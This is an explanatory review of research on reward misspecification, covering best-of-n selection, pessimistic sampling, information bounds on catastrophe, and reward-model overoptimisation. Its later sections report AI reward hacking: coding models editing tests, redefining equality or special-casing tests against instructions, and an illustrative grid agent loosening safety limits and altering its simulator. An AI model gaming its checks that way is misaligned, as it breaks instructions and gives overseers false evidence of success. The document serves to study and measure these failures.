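Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much a designer can gain by using an imperfect reward model to choose among a language model's answers instead of training the language model. They compare any method of choosing with a good policy that the designer would like to match. The coverage coefficient C of that policy is how many times more likely it is to give an answer than the base policy is, averaged over the answers it gives. For example, a policy that always gives an answer with base probability 0.001 has C = 1,000. C equals the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the base policy, plus 1.

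Accuracy and coverage together provably limit what any method can achieve. Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error under the base policy. For any method and any coverage coefficient C of at least 16 that the base policy allows, there is a problem in which the method falls short of the good policy by at least ¼ · e√C. With an error of 0.05 and C = 100, the shortfall is at least 0.125. More computation can't remove it, because the method can't distinguish a rare answer that is good from one that the reward model scores too highly.

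In best-of-n sampling, a larger n makes the sample more likely to contain a good answer, but it also makes rare errors more likely. Suppose the proxy's root-mean-square error is e before selection. Since selection makes no answer more than n times as likely, the mean squared error over the chosen answers is at most n·e², and the average error is at most e√n.

This limit can be close to the actual loss. With e = 0.01, a worthless answer that comes up once in 10,000 samples can be overrated by a full point. If this puts it above every other answer, best-of-n returns it 1% of the time with n = 100, 10% with n = 1,000 and 63% with n = 10,000.

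Huang and colleagues show that, for any sufficiently large n, some problem produces a shortfall of e√n, up to logarithmic factors. The problem can be different for each n, so the theorem doesn't imply that quality must fall on any one problem as n grows, although they describe it as showing that the loss grows with n. The result can also fall short of a good policy without being worse than the base policy.

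Even with the best choice of n, the guaranteed bound on the shortfall for best-of-n shrinks only like e^(2/3), while the theoretical limit shrinks like e. With e = 0.01 and C = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 0.1 and the limit is about 0.03. Best-of-n does match the limit's dependence on e if the good policy raises every answer's probability by at most a moderate factor. This is a much stronger requirement than a small C, because C is an average and can be small even if the policy makes a few very rare answers millions of times more likely.

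Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, limits the increase in any answer's probability separately from the number of samples. It chooses each answer with probability proportional to

base probability × max(0, (score − λ) / β)

where β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty. Weights grow in a straight line with the score, whereas a KL penalty makes them grow exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.01, no answer can become more than about 100 times likelier, however many samples the method draws. The worthless answer from the previous example would then come up about 1% of the time at most.

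The method uses one batch of samples to estimate λ. It then goes through a second batch, accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. With β close to e/√C, the shortfall matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. The designer has to choose β without knowing e or C, but for any fixed β, performance can decline only to a certain level, however many samples are used.

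On the GSM8K mathematics problems, best-of-n again improved accuracy and then reduced it as the number of samples grew. Accuracy didn't fall this way with pessimism, which stopped raising the proxy score beyond a certain number of samples. Best-of-n kept raising the proxy score while producing fewer correct answers.

### Training against every correlated reward

Liu and colleagues train a policy against the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. This reward has one part proportional to the proxy and another that falls in proportion to how many times more likely the policy has made each state and action. The second part therefore penalises the agent most for the behaviour whose probability it has increased by the largest factor.

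They compared this method with the chi-squared penalty from *Correlated Proxies*, applied to occupancy, or to answers for the language model. The figures below are gains over the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. These figures exclude behaviour that the base policy never showed.

| Environment | True gain with the penalty | True gain with worst-case training | Worst-case gain with the penalty | Worst-case gain with worst-case training |
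|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Gridworld | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

In the traffic, gridworld and language model experiments, worst-case training had a lower true gain than the penalty. This would be expected, because worst-case training protects against errors that were mostly absent.

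The negative values in the last column are harder to explain. Keeping the base policy gives a worst-case gain of zero, so a method that fully maximised the worst case could never end below zero, yet this one did in all five environments. The negative values also mean that neither method could guarantee the true gains in the table, or any improvement, at the assumed correlations, because the two bounds cross zero at the same point.

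Another comparison suggests that training fell well short of its objective. In traffic, the worst-case gain at r = 0.9 was −9,330 for a policy trained for r = 0.9 and −22 for a policy trained for r = 0.3. With perfect optimisation, the policy trained for 0.9 would have done at least as well as the other. The researchers recommend starting with a moderate r because it gave more robust policies, but this advice may partly reflect how hard the training was.

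Part of the difficulty probably comes from estimating how much likelier the new policy makes each state and action. Both methods get this estimate from a neural network trained to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. When the researchers trained this network more thoroughly for the penalty method in the traffic experiment, the policy spent about half as much time on behaviour that the base policy never showed. Its worst case also improved, but its true gain fell from 16.9 to 10.3.

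They also tested a version that considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. Using the proxy's own features, it gained 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic against the worst such reward. With the true reward's features, which included commuting time in traffic and political cost in the pandemic, the worst-case gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

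## How much must a designer specify before strong optimisation is safe?

Average error and correlation describe how well a proxy matches the true reward on familiar behaviour. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead consider how much information about the true reward the proxy contains. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that perfectly optimises a proxy with too little of this information does worse on average than an agent that acts at random.

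### Random behaviour and random goals

In Marklund and colleagues' model, the agent chooses one policy, the environment produces an outcome, and the true reward gives that outcome a value between −1 and 1. An outcome can be as detailed as the entire future of a power grid. Rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. Marklund and colleagues call such rewards consequentialist, as opposed to deontological rewards, which depend on the actions themselves (for example, on how well they imitate a person's).

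The true reward and the environment are uncertain, so both are drawn from a probability distribution, and every value is an average over it. The designer fixes the proxy knowing nothing about the environment beyond what the true reward implies. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. The upper one is the value of the best uninformed policy, which the agent picks without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward. The paper's example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. The robot falls over and lies there, achieving nothing but leaving the world about as good as it was.

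The lower one is the best average result of perfectly optimising an uninformed reward function. Here the robot is extremely competent, but its goal is arbitrary, such as maximising the scores that an untrained network assigns to camera images. It would rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images, and people would probably find very little of value in the result.

A designer can set the safety threshold anywhere between an "uninformed level" and the value of the best uninformed policy. The uninformed level is the lower value plus half a standard deviation of the true reward obtained. Marklund and colleagues call any average result below the threshold catastrophic. If the threshold is at the top of this range, results only slightly worse than random behaviour count as catastrophic. A true return that peaks and then falls isn't catastrophic as long as it ends above the threshold.

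### Why one safe outcome is not enough

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy can produce it. Let p be the largest attainability of any outcome, after averaging over possible environments. Theorem 1 states that if the agent's average true reward reaches a threshold T, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) · [T · log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) · log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))]

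bits of information about the true reward, where q is the uninformed level. The part in square brackets is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability T and one with probability q.

The information here is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. A message of k bits can't carry more than k bits of it, so the theorem also sets a minimum length for the designer's instructions. If the length of the message can vary, this minimum falls only slightly, by about 23 bits for a requirement of 2.3 million bits.

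The paper's toy case shows where the formula comes from. It has infinitely many outcomes, each either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0). Suppose 1% are safe, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, regardless of whether it is safe. Each policy leads to a single attainable outcome, and 90% of policies lead to safe ones, so a random policy is worth 0.9 on average. An agent with an arbitrary goal picks an attainable outcome without regard to safety, so it gets only 0.01 on average.

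Suppose each outcome has a random label from 1 to 1,000,000. After the designer fixes the proxy, a lottery picks one label, and only outcomes with that label are attainable. The chances are the same as before.

1. For each label, the agent would choose the outcome that the proxy rates highest. The proxy therefore determines a million choices in advance.
2. To get an average true reward of 0.5, the agent needs half of these choices to be safe.
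3. A blind choice is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information about the outcomes with that label.
4. Different labels have no outcomes in common and the rewards are independent, so information about one label is useless for the others. The total is at least 2.33 million bits, or about 0.29 megabytes.

Making some choices safer than others doesn't reduce the total, because the KL factor is convex. In this toy case, the bound is also fairly close to what the designer would need. If the proxy ranks about 693,000 safe outcomes above everything else, there is a 50% chance that at least one is attainable. Identifying them takes about 6.6 bits each, or 4.6 million bits in total, which is twice the bound.

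Theorem 1 extends the argument to other patterns of attainability and to rewards between −1 and 1. Its proof replaces negative rewards with zero to treat average rewards as probabilities. This replacement can raise the average by at most half a standard deviation, so q includes that margin. The toy case has no negative rewards, so q can be the average reward, 0.01, without the margin.

### Which numbers have to be extreme

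The table gives the minimum information for a threshold of 0.5.

| Uninformed level q | KL factor | Attainability of one in 1,000 | One in a million | One in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 bits | 92 bytes | 0.09 megabytes | 0.09 terabytes |
| 0.01 | 2.33 bits | 291 bytes | 0.29 megabytes | 0.29 terabytes |
| 0.0001 | 5.64 bits | 706 bytes | 0.71 megabytes | 0.71 terabytes |
| 0.000001 | 8.97 bits | 1,121 bytes | 1.12 megabytes | 1.12 terabytes |

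Lowering the uninformed level by a factor of 100,000 multiplies the requirement by only about 12, while lowering attainability by a factor of a million multiplies it by a million. So the conclusion that a designer would need a prohibitive amount of information depends mostly on attainability.

A person who says which of two answers is better supplies at most one bit, so the 0.29 megabytes needed at one in a million would take at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is expensive but possible. However, one in a million isn't low enough, and one in a trillion would take at least 2.3 trillion comparisons.

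Marklund and colleagues illustrate how much a designer must specify with the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could fix either fault after noticing it, but couldn't list every such fault in advance. The paper suggests that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes.

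These figures are guesses, and the one for a single outcome doesn't fit the theorem well. The KL factor measures the information needed to find a safe outcome, which can be far less than the length of its description. If one outcome in 100 is safe, 6.6 bits are enough to find one, even if writing it out would take a terabyte. For the KL factor to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the uninformed level would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. If the rewards of ordinary outcomes vary with a standard deviation of just 0.02, the level is at least 0.01 and the factor is at most 2.33 bits. (The theorem gives only a minimum, so the designer might still need much more information if good outcomes are extremely rare.)

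### When similar outcomes have similar values

Theorem 1 assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. Suppose the grid's log includes 40 random bits that nobody cares about. No policy can produce a particular log with probability above 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, so the theorem would require terabytes of information. It would require this much only because it treats two logs that differ in one irrelevant bit as having unrelated values.

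Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, different cells have independent rewards, and the agent knows which outcomes belong together. The same formula then applies, but it uses the attainability of a cell instead of a single outcome. In the log example, the 40 bits no longer matter because a cell contains every version of them.

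A policy always leads to some cell, so at least one of N cells must have an average attainability of 1/N or more. With 1,000 cells and an uninformed level of 0.01, the theorem therefore requires at most about 2,330 bits. The requirement can reach megabytes only if people's preferences vary independently across at least a million kinds of outcome.

Marklund and colleagues argue that generalising within cells is unlikely to make the task manageable. They assume a deterministic environment in which the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, so a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome. If a cell instead contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent can reach the cell 63% of the time, and the bound drops from 2.33 million bits to 3.7 bits. Real environments probably fall between these two cases,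 but the paper gives no evidence about where.

The theorem also makes the strong assumption that rewards are independent across a huge number of cells. If the true reward followed from a rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down, 1,000 bits would be enough to specify it exactly. Assuming independence rules out such a short description. The theorem therefore shows how much information is necessary if human preferences are that complex, but we would need separate evidence that they are.

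Attainability also depends on what the designer knows. In the toy case, a designer who could narrow the lottery from a million labels to 1,000 before choosing the proxy would need only a thousandth of the information. The same outcome can therefore be far more attainable for a designer who understands the environment well than for one who doesn't.

### Enough information can still be unsafe

Theorem 1 covers every proxy that contains too little information, but it describes averages over possible true rewards. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) instead fix the true values and ask whether any catastrophic proxy could pass an accuracy test. Their simplest model has finitely many states with values between 0 and 1, and a proxy passes the test if it is wrong about no more than a set fraction of them. They call a proxy catastrophic if every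 method of optimisation, taken to its limit, brings the true value down to that of the worst state.

If the true values are not all equal and no state has the maximum value of 1, such a proxy can pass whenever the test allows even one error. In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches on a railway. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9, diverting only one is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and diverting both causes a crash worth 0. A proxy that copies the first three values but gives the crash 1 is wrong about only one of the four states, yet maximising it causes the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million states, and the test would have to rule out an error in any of them.

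Perfect states, those with a true value of 1, provide some protection. No state can score above 1, so a bad state can have the highest proxy score alone only if the proxy underrates every perfect state. If a tenth of the states are perfect and there are at least three different true values, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about more than a tenth of all states. Proxies with fewer errors can still do harm under some methods of optimisation.

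The faulty proxy for 20 switches would contain almost all the information about the true values. So meeting the information requirement in Theorem 1 doesn't make a proxy safe, although it is necessary under the theorem's assumptions.

### Why default behaviour does better

In the toy case, 90% of policies are safe but only 1% of attainable outcomes are. Theorem 1 requires the true reward to be independent of which outcome distributions are attainable, so knowing which ones are attainable doesn't help identify the good ones. But the theorem allows the true reward to affect which policies lead to which outcomes, so ordinary policies can tend to lead to good outcomes.

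A reward that depends only on outcomes can't reflect this tendency. Suppose a proxy gives 1 point to 60% of safe outcomes and 40% of unsafe ones, and 0 to the rest. An agent that picks any attainable outcome with 1 point gets a safe one only 1.5% of the time, because so few outcomes are safe. A second agent, with the same proxy and the same knowledge of the environment, tries policies at random in a perfect simulator and uses the first that scores 1 point. It gets a safe outcome 93% of the time.

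The paper's rule for breaking ties makes the agent consider only outcomes. If several outcome distributions have the same expected proxy reward, the agent chooses by their position on a fixed list, regardless of which policies lead to them. Without this rule, the theorem would fail for a proxy that gives every outcome the same score. Such a proxy contains no information, but an agent that broke ties in favour of a default policy would still get the value of that policy. Similarly, a reward for following the default policy would need no information about the true reward, but it would be deontological.

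Calibrating the proxy doesn't solve the problem either, because a proxy fixed in advance can't reflect what is later learned from the environment about the true reward. A penalty for departing from what would have happened without the agent could, because that baseline depends on the environment, but the theorem doesn't cover such penalties.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives three reasons why the default course tends to be good. People have shaped the world to suit themselves, they continue to improve it, and their preferences evolved under the conditions they live in. For example, people need oxygen and the air contains it, though nobody chose the oxygen level.

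They illustrate the effect of human activity with a 48 by 48 grid of locations. The designer most wants to be near one location and most wants to avoid another. People have already moved the world towards the good location and continue to do so. Without an agent, the expected return is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from continued improvement. A path unrelated to the designer's preferences has an expected return of 0.

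This follow-up also replaces the lower reference point. Marklund and colleagues now consider it a problem to define catastrophe by what a competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, because that depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. They instead use the value of a sequence of states drawn, independently of the true reward, from the distribution with the shortest computer program. In Minecraft, for instance, a short program could fill every cell of the world with a random block. The random world would almost never contain a building, so a designer who had spent years on a city would lose nearly everything, but it would still be much better than a city built to be as unpleasant as possible.

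The new upper reference point is the value of deploying no agent. The degree of catastrophe is how far the agent's average performance falls below this value, as a fraction of the distance to the lower reference point. Knocking over a vase therefore counts as a tiny fraction of a catastrophe.

The new lower reference point doesn't affect the calculation for Theorem 1. Under that theorem, every outcome has the same distribution of rewards, so any outcome chosen without reference to the true reward has the same expected value, whether the choice comes from an arbitrary goal or a short program. A brief search found no published replies from other researchers to the original paper.

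### Optimising less, or asking later

Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a tiny amount of information can help if the agent doesn't optimise too hard. Their Theorem 3 (Goldilocks' Law) applies when there are finitely many policies and outcomes. The agent starts with an even mix of the best uninformed policies. It then maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from that mix. This is the usual KL-penalised objective, and a larger λ means more optimisation pressure.

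If there is some chance that the starting policies differ in true return, then for any positive limit on information, some proxy within that limit and some λ > 0 give the agent a higher average true return than the best uninformed policy. The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. As λ increases from zero, the average true return initially rises at a rate equal to that multiple times the average variance in true return among the starting policies.

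Too much optimisation can reverse the gain. Suppose there are 1,000 attainable outcomes, of which 10 are safe. In the starting mix, 90% of policies lead to safe outcomes, and the other 10% are spread evenly over the unsafe ones. The proxy correctly gives safe outcomes 1 point and unsafe ones 0, except for one unsafe outcome that mistakenly gets 2.

| λ | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
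| 1 | 96% |
| 3.4 | 99.3% |
| 7 | 89% |
| 10 | 29% |
| No limit | 0% |

At first, the agent mainly avoids outcomes with 0 points. The mistaken outcome stays rare for a while because only about one starting policy in 10,000 leads to it, but its higher score eventually outweighs that initial rarity.

Theorem 3 guarantees that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them, and the gain may be tiny. Developers can limit optimisation by keeping a policy close to a base policy or by stopping training early, but Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this also limits what the agent can achieve.

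The paper suggests continual feedback as a way to reduce risk without giving up as much capability. In its toy model, the designer has to plan for a million possible lotteries because the proxy is fixed before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. If the designer could give information after the lottery, 2.33 bits could be enough for a 50% chance of a safe outcome, instead of 2.33 million. The agent could also describe attainable outcomes one at a time and ask whether each is safe, which would take about 100 questions on average to find a safe one. This assumes that the designer can judge the descriptions correctly and that the agent asks before acting. The paper leaves open when continual feedback would prevent a catastrophe in general.

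It also leaves open what happens when developers stop training early and deploy a model with frozen parameters. Such a model doesn't explicitly maximise a reward while people use it, although it might behave as if it did. According to the abstract, the results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". The theorems place few restrictions on how developers obtain the proxy, but the catastrophic result also requires an agent that fully optimises it.

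## Do large trained models meet the assumptions?

Most of the theorems assume some combination of four things: that training comes close to the proxy's maximum, that the reward stays fixed, that the proxy's errors have a known type of tail, and that the data cover the behaviour training produces. Experiments on trained networks provide evidence about each assumption, but they rarely use the largest models. Many of these experiments show only that a model exploits the proxy. Far fewer measure true performance throughout a training run, which is necessary to see whether it rises and then falls.

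### A reward model that stands in for people

Drawing the curve of true return requires measuring it throughout training, and paying people to judge answers at every stage is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model scored pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring one in each pair as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

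The gold score rose and then fell, both with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α controls the early gains and β controls how quickly they shrink. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It also fit the new data, which is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they had already seen. Neither formula can hold at every distance, because both eventually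 fall without limit and a finite set of answers has a lowest gold score.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, while in reinforcement learning a single α fitted every size. If α is 1, reducing β from 1/2 to 1/3 raises the peak gold score from 1.36 to 2.46 and moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 55. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same data four times made no difference.

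The design measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between people's labels and what they want, as when a labeller picks an answer that only looks right. The proxies and the gold model also came from the same family of networks, so their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person.

### What later experiments confirmed

Some newer methods train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

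The 2022 experiment found no neat rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, gold rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a policy learns about them from M comparisons. If K is the KL divergence from the base policy, the average gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

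where p is the chance that a given response is a suitable answer to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy knows nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best suitable response among those 2M. The best of N normal draws grows only like √(2 log N). If p is 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts the ceiling by about 37%, and with 300,000 comparisons a KL divergence beyond about 13 nats can't lift it further.

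The test of the rule used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. The peak gold gain followed √(log M) closely, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M than it is for √(log M) specifically.

This work explains how high the peak can be, but not why the gold score falls after it. The proxy in the proof equals the expected true reward given the comparisons, and with such a proxy true reward levels off instead of falling. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

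### Does training get close to the proxy's maximum?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied how well an agent could search by training networks of different sizes on nine proxies they wrote for four environments (traffic, a pandemic, glucose monitoring and the Atari game Riverraid). For five of the proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those cases the drop was abrupt, so a designer extrapolating from the smaller networks would have had little warning. In the traffic simulator, for example, smaller networks let the automated car merge onto the highway, while networks above a certain size stopped it on the ramp.

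Under most of the trained policies, the proxy and the true reward still had a clearly positive correlation. It was negative only for the merging cars, so a poor correlation doesn't explain the drops.

The other four proxies caused no drop. One of them rewarded the Atari plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned them points.

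Most of these comparisons are between finished networks, so they don't trace a training run. The exception is an Atari proxy that underpenalises jerky movement. With more training steps, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell, which is Goodharting. This seems to be one of the four proxies the paper lists as causing no drop, presumably because the list is based on network size. The count of five in nine therefore depends on the measure of capability.

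Larger networks don't always do more harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence. This may differ from Pan and colleagues' results because their networks had to learn everything from the reward, so the small ones may never have found the harmful policy. A pretrained language model of either size can already write the kind of answer that a reward model overrates. However, a comparison of only two sizes can't establish much.

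Recent training runs can come very close to the maximum reward on their training tasks. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), language models of up to 8 billion parameters learn from a rubric, a checklist that a grader applies to each answer. Without the paper's remedy, the average training reward late in training was 98% for medical questions and 95% for science questions. On other question sets in the same fields, the proxy score averaged about 69% and 88%. Near-optimal search is therefore a reasonable assumption for the tasks a model trains on, but much less so for new tasks.

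### Does the reward stay fixed?

Developers who use human feedback often collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* calculates that if training covers the same distance d with k successive reward models instead of one, the gold score should rise by βd · log k. In the example with α = 1 and β = 1/2, using four reward models would raise the score at the single-model peak from 1.36 to 3.24. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. The experiment tested neither assumption. Wang and colleagues are less hopeful. They argue that a model and its evaluator adapt to each other and often end up with the same blind spots.

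A coding agent may be able to change its own reward, because the tests that score its work are often files it can edit. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models take advantage of this. It modified tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of real faults in large software projects. In a "one-off" version of each task, the expected result of one test was changed to contradict the specification. In a "conflicting" version, a test was added that contradicted an existing one. The models were told to put the specification first and not to modify the tests. A program that follows the specification fails at least one test, so a model can pass only by violating these instructions.

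GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. How often models cheated also depended heavily on their instructions.

| Conflicting tasks from | Instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Follow the specification and pass all tests | over 85% | over 85% |
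| LiveCodeBench | Stop and explain if a test is wrong | 1% | 33% |
| SWE-bench | Stop and explain if a test is wrong | 54% | 49% |
| SWE-bench | The same, with a way to hand the task to a person | 9% | 12% |

Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, which read-only access prevents. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised a particular test, redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, or counted calls so that the same input could give two different results. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made the models worse at the original tasks.

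Formally, the reward function stays fixed if the test files are treated as part of the environment's state. It then always rewards passing whatever tests are present, and the theorems about fixed rewards apply. But the designer must then compare the proxy with the true reward in every state where the agent has rewritten the tests, and in those states the two can differ completely.

### How heavy are the tails?

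According to the theorems about tails, a heavy-tailed reward can make a KL penalty useless. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

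Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side. The Hill estimator, which settles at a steady value as one moves into a heavy tail, didn't settle. The smaller model's scores for random tokens looked normal too. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. They had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and one outlier was slight evidence of a heavy tail, but the plots were consistent with a light one.

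Samples of this size give little information about very rare outputs, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring texts with a method designed to find inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but Llama would write it with a probability of about e^(−1,340). A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.4 nats from Llama and gain 0.019 in average reward. (The paper gives 0.026, which doesn't match its other figures.) If the scores are normally distributed, a policy with the same KL divergence that favored ordinary high-scoring texts would gain about 5 standard deviations.

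So for these two models, the policy used in the theorem, which on rare occasions exploits enormous errors, looks like a bad way to earn reward. The finding doesn't show much more than that, because best-of-n with 60,000 samples would reach further into the tail than the 16,000 Llama texts do, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The experiments also measured the reward rather than its error. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't guarantee it, since a heavy tail in the error could cancel one in the true value.

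Kwa and colleagues suspect that the fall in the 2022 experiment came from a dependence between error and true value. This dependence may arise because whatever produces a large error in a reward model also makes the answer worse. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too.

Tails hardly matter when rewards come from tests, because a test suite that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure has no extreme scores. The proportion of passes that are false matters more.

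### Do the data cover what training produces?

Optimisation favours responses that are rare in a reward model's data. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy's average accuracy matters much less than its accuracy among high-quality responses. This fits the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues measured, since each step up in quality is rarer and takes many more comparisons to find. But accuracy among good responses isn't enough if the proxy overrates some mediocre responses so much that they score highest.

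Rewards that check answers automatically also have gaps. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, and that unit tests can check only some things. On ordinary tasks, passing the tests is good evidence that a program works, but on ImpossibleBench's altered tasks every pass is a violation. Someone who had checked the tests only on ordinary tasks would have no data on the altered ones, so their coverage would be incomplete.

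### Exploiting a score without getting worse

A model can exploit its reward more and more while its true performance keeps improving. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem honestly in 0.1% of attempts, passes by rewriting the tests in 1%, and fails otherwise. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the probability of every passing attempt by the same factor, so the ratio of honest passes to false ones stays at 1 to 10. As the penalty weakens, the share of attempts in which the model rewrites the tests rises toward 91%, while true performance, the share it solves honestly, rises from 0.1% toward 9%.

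This holds for any pass/fail reward that accepts all correct solutions. If true performance does fall in such a setting, the cause must be a difference between real training and the ideal. One plausible cause is that a network uses the same parameters for every problem. Rewriting the tests earns the reward on every problem, while each correct solution earns it on only one, so a network that learns to rewrite tests on hard problems may also do so on easy ones instead of solving them.

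*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small language models with rewards from tests and then tried them on harder problems from the programming site LeetCode. Among the answers that passed the visible tests, 14% were cheats for one model and about 10% for two others. These figures don't measure whether the number of honest solutions fell.

The same limit applies to the best-known recent measurement. METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR usually reports a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model broke the rules or used a loophole. By that rule, the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting the same runs as successes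 gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times as long. R&D World reports that leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because doing so removed the data for several of the longest tasks.

METR considers none of these a robust measurement of the model's abilities. It detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.) The figures of 11.3 and 270 hours are close to a true score and a proxy score, but both describe one finished model. They would be evidence of Goodharting only if an earlier version from the same training run had done better under the strict rule. Even the strict figure describes a very capable model, since Transformer puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

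### True performance during training

*Rubric Dropout* tracks a separate gold score throughout training, using questions outside the training set. In the medical run, the gold score and the proxy rose together until about step 240, when the gold score reached 31.2%. By step 600, the proxy had risen to 72%, while the gold score had fallen to about 28%. In the science run, the gold score peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 22 points within the 600 steps. This is Goodharting in the strict sense, with a recent training method and a grader's score as the reward.

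The science result is stronger than the medicine result. The reported peak is the highest of many noisy measurements, so it is subject to the winner's curse. That could explain some of the 3-point drop in medicine, but hardly the 22-point drop in science. The drop also concerns new questions, where the paper finds the most damage.

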